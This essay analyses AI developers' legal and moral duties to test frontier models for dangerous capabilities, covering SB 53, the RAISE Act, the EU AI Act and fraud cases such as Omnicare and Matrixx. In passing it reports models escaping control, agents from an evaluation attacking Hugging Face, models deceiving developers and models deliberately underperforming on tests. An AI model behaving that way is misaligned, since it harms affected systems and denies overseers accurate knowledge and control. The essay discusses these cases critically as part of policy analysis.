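A court might well consider dangerous abilities mission critical for a company whose main product is an AI model. But *Caremark* requires a reporting system, not any particular test. Directors who receive a safety report every quarter have probably met the duty, even if the report leaves out a biology test that would have alarmed them. Directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a member of the public harmed by the model can't sue them for breaching it.

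### What the AI rules punish

AI rules can penalise a developer for a false statement, for failing to report, or for failing to test.

| | False statement | Failure to report | Failure to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, including misleading ones | Yes | Only if the developer's own published framework promised the test |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Much as in California |
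| EU AI Act | Yes, in answer to the European Commission's requests | Yes | Yes, for the most powerful models |
| White House accord | No legal penalty | No legal penalty | No legal penalty |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It addresses *catastrophic risk*, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control.

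A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses whether its models have dangerous capabilities. If the developer commits to 300 attempts at each hacking problem with safeguards removed, making only 30 is a violation. But the attorney general will struggle to prove that the developer did too little if it committed only to "appropriate evaluations". The developer can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

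The reporting duties depend heavily on which tests the developer has chosen to run. A large developer that releases a model must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise, but because the framework must also cover internal use, a developer that promised an assessment and skipped it could still be liable for breaking the promise.

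Developers have 15 days to report a *critical safety incident*, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Both periods start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly may have longer to report it. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments changed the definition so that some kinds of incident count only if they cause actual harm. The breaches in 2026, in which models reached real companies' systems, might therefore fall outside this duty unless a model had also deceived its developer in a way that greatly increased the risk of catastrophe.

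SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so a sincere belief based on no inquiry may not be enough. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that developers can protect themselves by saying less about catastrophic risk. This is a real danger in interviews and blog posts, where companies can stay silent, but less so in the report that a large developer must publish when it releases a new model.

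The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million before amendments. For the smallest company subject to the heavier duties, that is 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 may have more effect through its record-keeping rules and its protection for employees. A developer can redact trade secrets or security details from what it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Every quarter, it must also share reports from its anonymous employee channel with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing. Directors who ignored such a warning would find it harder to claim that they had tried to oversee safety.

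New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers could hardly have complied without testing for such harm. Amendments in 2026 replaced that version with duties close to California's, though developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations.

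Article 55 of the EU AI Act directly requires providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* to test them. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be in this category. Providers must use state-of-the-art methods, including *adversarial testing*, in which testers try to make the model do harm. They must also assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

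The Act applies these duties from August 2025 and lets the European Commission fine providers from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider's documents are insufficient, the Commission can demand access to the model and have it evaluated, so it can get results even if the company says it has none.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail on what a good test involves. Under its safety chapter, developers should put enough effort into elicitation to match what criminals could realistically achieve, and should guard against models that deliberately underperform. They should also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety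 chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that it does.

**The White House accord.** In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump that nobody can enforce in court. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal safety controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might discover that a company had skipped a test, and the committee would make it harder for directors to deny responsibility for safety.

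### Promises to test

Developers had been making voluntary promises for years before the accord. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before deploying them. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024 was more specific, calling for a new assessment whenever a model had used at least four times as much effective computing power in risky areas as the last one fully tested, or six months of improvements to its training and tools had accumulated.

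A trigger like this makes a skipped test easier to notice, because the company has said in advance when the test is due. An engineer who cancels the test has to explain why the trigger did not apply, but might have had nothing to explain if no test had been scheduled. California requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, which turns some of these promises into legal duties. Elsewhere in the United States, regulators may be able to treat a broken promise as deceptive advertising, but they would have to show that it misled consumers about something that mattered to them.

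This approach rewards cautious drafting, because a company can break a promise to run a specific test but probably can't break a promise to "consider" testing. Anthropic's numerical trigger exposed the company to more criticism than a vaguer policy would have, although the trigger was more useful to outsiders.

### Federal attempts to override state rules

SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law overrides, or *preempts*, it. Congress had passed no such law by the start of December 2026. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) describes states acting without comprehensive federal legislation. The Trump administration had tried to discourage them with an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, but none of these is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No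 President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

Political pressure can still remove testing rules without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over it. The new version relies on notices, and EPIC, a privacy group, said it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". In Utah, the White House told a senior senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the state senate, although a House committee had approved it without dissent.

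The leading federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an earlier draft by the same pair that would have overridden state laws for three years. Section 9(b) of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The list omits testing, but a state that could not require transparency or audits would have trouble checking whether a developer had done any.

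On 19 November Trahan proposed turning the clause into a *floor*, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than federal law does. She had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, but it is unclear what form their AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A state could probably keep a strict duty to test under a floor, but under the July wording that would depend on whether courts saw the duty as a form of auditing or transparency.

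### Negligence or strict liability for AI

Until regulation becomes stronger, the United States will rely heavily on injury lawsuits to govern AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that these lawsuits should rest mainly on negligence. He prefers its flexible standard of reasonable care because AI models have so many uses. He also thinks negligence takes better account of benefits to the public that earn the developer nothing.

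He would change negligence law in two ways. Courts would allow more claims for purely economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also adopt a *malfunction doctrine*, which already exists in product liability. If a model managing a customer's accounts transferred her savings to a stranger, that behaviour would be enough for her to take her case to a jury. She would not first have to find out which test the developer had neglected, and the developer could not get her case dismissed just because its files contained no evidence of carelessness.

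Other scholars prefer strict liability, at least for the worst harms. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who would apply the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to catastrophic harm from AI, and Gabriel Weil, who would combine strict liability with punitive damages. A strictly liable developer must pay even if it tested carefully, so it gains nothing by arguing that its testing was reasonable. It should therefore run any test that reduces its expected payouts by more than the test costs.

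This incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the developer can pay. If a company worth $10 billion risks causing $100 billion of damage, other people would bear at least 90% of the loss, so the company may skip a test that is well worth running for society. Compulsory insurance could help, though an insurer would face the same uncertainty about what the model can do.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of lawsuits in general can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, much as Wagner argued about chemical manufacturers. He concludes that liability after harm has occurred is "in certain respects perverse" as a way to govern advanced AI, and that government or independent experts need the power to check beforehand that developers are investigating properly.

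### Compulsory records and outside audits

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proposes that regulation start by requiring developers to produce the missing evidence. It distinguishes *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In food regulation, for example, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. The paper accepts that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argues it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner.

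The fifteen proposed measures include internal risk assessments, independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Developers would have to give the authorities full records and publish redacted versions. Courts could compare a developer's records with its competitors'. If four companies had tested whether their products could help with biological weapons, a fifth that had not would have to explain why to a judge.

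Required records are meant to make people take more care, because they know that a court or the public may read what they wrote. Where records are voluntary, the same knowledge gives people a reason to write nothing down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a potential liability could later be used against them, and GM's employees stopped taking notes at safety meetings for similar reasons. If a regulator requires an assessment, companies can no longer protect themselves by not writing one, because its absence is itself a violation.

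A duty to disclose results can discourage testing, so the proposal requires developers to conduct risk assessments as well as report them. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States, and found that only the EU and South Korea had fully adopted this requirement. None had fully required independent assessments or given courts the power to compare developers' records.

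An outside auditor can look for tests that a developer should have run but didn't. The auditor needs access to test plans and the freedom to run new tests, since a review of completed reports will miss a test that nobody carried out. The developer should also not be able to replace an auditor for asking awkward questions. To prevent this, a regulator could choose the auditor and bill the developer.

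### Cost, empty compliance and premature standards

Industry groups object to the cost of AI regulation. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster AI adoption would raise tax revenue. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use in judging what a duty to test would cost. The association's chief executive, Matt Schruers, makes a stronger argument that inconsistent state rules burden small companies most. States could reduce that burden by accepting one another's test reports and exempting small developers, as California does for its heavier duties.

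Individual tests can be cheap for a large developer. One run of AISI's hardest hacking test with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000, or 0.01% of the revenue at which California's heavier duties begin. But building such a test can take months, and trials with human participants need staff, laboratories and time. A sensible duty would require the cheap tests first, and the expensive ones only if the early results gave some reason for concern.

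Casper and colleagues reply that process rules cost much less than substantive ones, and that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. They also argue that if test results lead to stricter regulation, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers. That is a good reason for society to want the tests, but a developer that expects a bad result to bring stricter rules still has a reason to avoid testing, so testing has to be compulsory.

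A developer can also comply with a testing requirement without learning much. It could hire a friendly firm to do an audit, give it two days with the model and file a long report. Blue Bell's directors could point to regulations, inspections and managers' briefings, but they had no system of their own for learning about listeria. The best protection is to let someone else repeat or extend the test, as the European Commission can. If a regulator did this for a few models each year, without announcing which, every developer would have a reason to run its own tests properly.

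AI evaluation is also so new that a legislature could easily require the wrong test. A law that named METR's task suite, for example, would now require a measurement that METR itself no longer trusts for the best models. Article 55 avoids this by requiring methods that reflect the state of the art, but developers are then less sure what will satisfy the regulator. A law could reduce that doubt by naming the dangers developers must test for and leaving the methods to guidance that experts revise every few months. A developer could then use a newer method if it explained why, but the lack of a standard test would not excuse it from testing for a danger named in the law.

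## Whether declining to test can amount to concealment

Few laws name the tests an AI developer must run, so a developer can often decline one without breaking any rule. Suppose a developer's last three models solved 5%, 20% and 55% of a set of hacking problems, and its new model is ten times larger than the last one. The company's safety policy requires two months of extra work on safeguards before release if the new model scores above 80%. The head of research has booked the test for a weekend, at a cost of $50,000. He cancels it, and the system card says, "We have no evidence that this model would be dangerous in the hands of hackers."

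The company has no score to hide, but a critic could argue from five premises that it has done something just as bad:

1. *Belief.* The developer thinks the model probably has a hazardous capability.
2. *Test.* A useful test is available at reasonable cost.
3. *Motive.* The developer declines the test because of what the answer would oblige it to do.
4. *Statement.* It makes a statement about the capability, or owes somebody one.
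5. *Reliance.* The audience assumes that the statement is an informed one.

The critic concludes that the refusal deprives the audience of the truth as hiding a result would.

### How well the premises hold up

The belief premise limits the argument to dangers that somebody at the company already suspects. Respondents to *Expert Survey* (2025), on priorities for AI reliability and security research, thought testers might be able to detect abilities they suspect but would find unexpected ones much harder to detect. The critic also doesn't need this argument if the staff are already certain of a danger. In the example they can't be certain, because the earlier scores make a result above 80% likely but the remaining problems may be much harder than the rest.

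A test is useful if its result could change what the developer or its audience does. The weekend test easily meets this condition, because the company's policy specifies what would follow from a high score. A six-month trial with human participants might not meet the cost condition.

*Expert Survey* notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists "not running relevant tests" and "not reporting key results" together as ways a company could sandbag an evaluation. Grouping them makes sense from the point of view of the system card's readers, who lack the score in either case. But they would lack it whatever the company's reason, so a critic needs to establish a motive only to show that the company is as blameworthy as one that hid a score.

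If the developer says nothing and owes nobody a statement, its silence is a pure omission and the argument fails. If it does make a statement, that statement can be misleading even when phrased as an opinion. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015), investors sued a company that had told them it believed it was obeying the law. The court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead through what it leaves out. For example, a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" in a share-offering document without having consulted a lawyer may mislead investors, who would expect it to have made some legal inquiry.

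Detail strengthens that impression. In the court's example, a chief executive who says she believes she has 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse implies a more careful investigation than one who says she believes she has enough to meet demand. Similarly, "We believe the model cannot complete more than three steps of this attack" suggests more strongly that someone tested the model than "We believe the model is safe" does.

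The reliance premise depends on what readers expect. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, investors read an opinion in light of any hedges and disclaimers around it and the customs of the industry. The premise fails if the system card lists the tests the company did not run, or if readers know that developers of this kind never run them. But customs change, and now that several leading developers publish hacking tests, readers of a new system card are more likely to assume that its developer ran one. Silence about a missing test has therefore become more misleading.

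### Concealing a capability and concealing the lack of a test

A critic could accuse the developer of concealing that its model is dangerous, or of concealing that it cancelled the test. Only hiding the cancellation would be concealment in the strict sense.

The company cannot conceal the capability, because nobody there knows that the model has it. The law may still treat the company as though it knew, as American courts do when a case meets the requirements of *Global-Tech*. A similar idea appears much earlier in the House of Lords' decision in *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed a government department's consent. They honestly believed their statement because they had assumed that consent was a formality, so they had not committed fraud. Lord Herschell added that someone who made a false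 statement after he had "purposely abstained from inquiring" would be "just as fraudulent as if he had knowingly stated that which was false". This remark did not decide the case, since the directors had not avoided the facts, and it covers avoidance only when the person makes a false statement.

A company that declines to test its product knows that it ran no test, so it can conceal that. The drug company Matrixx sold a cold remedy called Zicam. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects Statistical Significance Requirement in 10b-5 Action* says Matrixx had received reports from medical professionals of users who had lost their sense of smell, along with studies of a biological link to Zicam's key ingredient. Matrixx had done no study of its own to prove or disprove the link. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* says the company still publicly dismissed the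 reports and claimed that Zicam's safety was well established.

In 2011 the Supreme Court allowed investors' fraud suit against Matrixx to proceed, deciding only that their allegations were sufficient. Robbins Geller, a law firm that represents investors, quotes the court as finding it most significant that Matrixx had "suggested that studies had confirmed that Zicam does not cause anosmia", or loss of smell, when it had conducted none. Matrixx later said that the available evidence could not settle whether Zicam's active ingredient was to blame. If that was true, Matrixx could not have concealed that Zicam destroyed people's sense of smell, because it did not know, but it did know that it had never studied the question.

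The accusation that a developer hid the fact that it had not run a test is also easier to prove. An investigator needs the test schedule, the system card and some reason to think readers cared about the test. She does not have to show how likely the staff thought a dangerous score was.

### Objections to the argument

A defender of the company can correctly object that it didn't know whether the product had the capability, so declining the test did not conceal what the test would have found. But by saying "We have no evidence," the company hid its three earlier scores, its expectation of a high one and its cancellation of the test, all of which it did know.

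He can also point out that every developer omits countless tests. Twenty dangers, ten kinds of target and five harnesses make 1,000 combinations, and nobody would read a list of the omitted ones. But the critic's argument covers only affordable tests for dangers that staff think probable, and there may be only three or four of those. *Omnicare* similarly allows that an opinion about whether a practice is legal does not mislead merely because it omits one junior lawyer's doubts, if six senior colleagues approved the practice. The objection shows that the company had no duty to disclose every omitted test, but it should still have mentioned the hacking test.

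Motive is hard to prove. The head of research may have had five reasons for cancelling the test, four of them respectable, and may not know himself which was decisive. Lord Herschell thought a court could judge whether someone held a belief by asking whether a reasonable person in his position would have held it. Such inferences will often be inconclusive, so the difficulty of proving motive remains a valid objection wherever a penalty depends on a deliberate refusal to test. The objection is much weaker when the accusation is of hiding the fact that no test was done. The investors in *Omnicare* sued under a law that covers even innocent omissions, and the good-faith exemption in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, covers only reasonable statements.

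A developer can fairly say that some tests are too risky to run, because they can create the danger they look for. In July 2026, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face started in an OpenAI evaluation. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that his office called it "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. These are allegations, and Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

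This is a good reason to decline a particular test, but the developer may be able to isolate the network better, watch the agents more closely or test each step of an attack separately. If it still can't test the model safely, it has a poor case for releasing the model to people who will use it on the open internet, and no excuse for misdescribing its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that methods for drawing more dangerous capabilities out of a model could be sensitive to share. A developer can keep such a method secret and still say whether it ran the test.

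The remaining objection is that a test which gives only a lower bound may not be very informative. That depends on how good the test is, and a good one is informative whether the model passes or fails. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that its model can break into a certain kind of network. A model with this ability would pass the test 80% of the time, and a model without it never would. If the model passes, the developer can be sure that it has the ability. If it fails, the chance drops from 60% to 23%, because a capable model that fails (60% × 20% = 12%) is much less likely than an incapable one (40%).

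If the test detected only 5% of capable models, a model's failure would lower the chance that it is capable from 60% to 59%. The audience loses almost no information when a developer declines such a test, so the objection still holds for weak tests when no better one is available. But a developer that calls a test uninformative can't also cite its model's failure on it as evidence of safety.

### A test cancelled after a steep trend

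All five premises hold for the company that cancelled its weekend hacking test. If it is large enough to need a published framework in California, and the framework promised the test, it has broken SB 53. Its system card probably breaks the law too, if the danger was catastrophic as the statute defines it, because the rising scores were evidence and the company could not reasonably say it had none. Under a statute that requires knowledge, a prosecutor could argue willful blindness, but would have to prove that the head of research thought the capability highly probable. If the EU's duty to test covers the model, the company probably broke that duty as well.

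Morally, the company is close to one that ran the test and hid a score of 85%. It is a little less sure of the danger, but it gave up an easy chance to protect people to save two months, and then gave readers a false impression of what it knew.

### A model used only inside the company

Another developer has used a model for eight months to write code on its own servers. Staff suspect that it is good at hacking but have never evaluated it, and the company has told no one outside about the model.

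Declining to test a model used only inside the company may well be legal in California. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* explains that developers have to publish a report on a model only when they make it available to a third party. A large developer's framework must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but the law does not define that word. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, add that the law sets no minimum standard for the developer's plan. The company therefore breaks the law if it promised an evaluation and skipped it, or if its reports to the state suggest that it has checked the model. European law is less clear. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that building a model into a system for the company's own use would usually bring it under the AI Act, but Delaney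 and colleagues note that the Act doesn't explicitly say whether it covers internal use.

The company isn't deceiving the public, because it has made no statement to them, but it may still be reckless. Internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's systems. One of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack had not been released, according to CBS News. People outside the company also can't take precautions against a model they have never heard of. Anthropic, for example, had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally for six weeks before announcing it. A company that hasn't tested its internal model for hacking ability should do so, and until then it should tell its board and the regulator that it hasn't. Delaney and colleagues recommend a risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier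 model internally, which would make a missing evaluation much easier to notice.

### A weak test reported as a full one

A third developer gives its model one attempt at each of ten hacking problems, with no tools and with its safeguards on. The model refuses most of them. The developer writes in the system card, "We evaluated the model's hacking abilities and found no dangerous capability."

This is a half-truth if the staff knew that the test could not have found much. It would probably violate SB 53 if it concerned a catastrophic risk, and a customer who relied on it when buying the model might have a claim for deception. If the staff sincerely thought the test was adequate, a court would have to consider whether that belief was reasonable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists similar methods that a company could use on outside testers, such as giving them a weaker version of the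 model or one trained to refuse.

A developer that does this knowingly is often morally worse than one that says nothing about hacking, because its readers will think someone has looked for the danger and will be less likely to look for it themselves.

### A refusal announced with reasons

Another company writes in its system card: "We have not tested whether this model can help someone make a dangerous virus. We think it probably can give some help, but we cannot run the test securely. We have applied the safeguards we would use if the test had shown that it can."

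If this is true, the company isn't concealing anything. The reliance premise fails, because no reader could think that the company had run the test. But being open about not testing does not remove a legal duty to test. The company may still be in breach in Europe, and it would be in breach in California if its framework promised this test. Removing the promise from the framework afterwards would not excuse the skipped test.

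Whether declining to test is morally defensible depends on the company's reasons and on what it does next. Its security problem is a good reason not to test, and its safeguards make the release easier to defend. If it had written "We have not tested because a bad result would delay our launch", it would have been honest but still reckless. A warning in a system card lets customers choose another model, but it doesn't protect people who might catch the virus and had no choice. The stated reason must also be the real one. If the company had a secure laboratory and was only worried about the launch date, citing security would conceal its motive.

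### A small developer without means

Eight people train a small model to help chemistry students, using far less computing power than the Californian and European thresholds. They worry that it could give instructions for making poisons, but cannot afford a trial with human participants. They release it and say nothing about the danger.

SB 53 and the EU's duty to test the most powerful models do not apply to the eight developers. If one of them crossed California's computing threshold but had annual revenue below $500 million, it would need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date and intended uses. The law would still bar it from misleading people about catastrophic risk. The developers could also be liable for negligence if someone is poisoned, or for deception if they told a school that they had checked the model.

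Morally, a lack of money excuses them from the human trial but not from a cheaper test. They could spend an afternoon asking the model for poison recipes and have a chemist check the answers. If they can't afford a chemist either, they should not give the model to students while they think it is probably dangerous. If they come to think the danger is small, they could reasonably release the model, as long as they tell the school they have not tested it for this danger.
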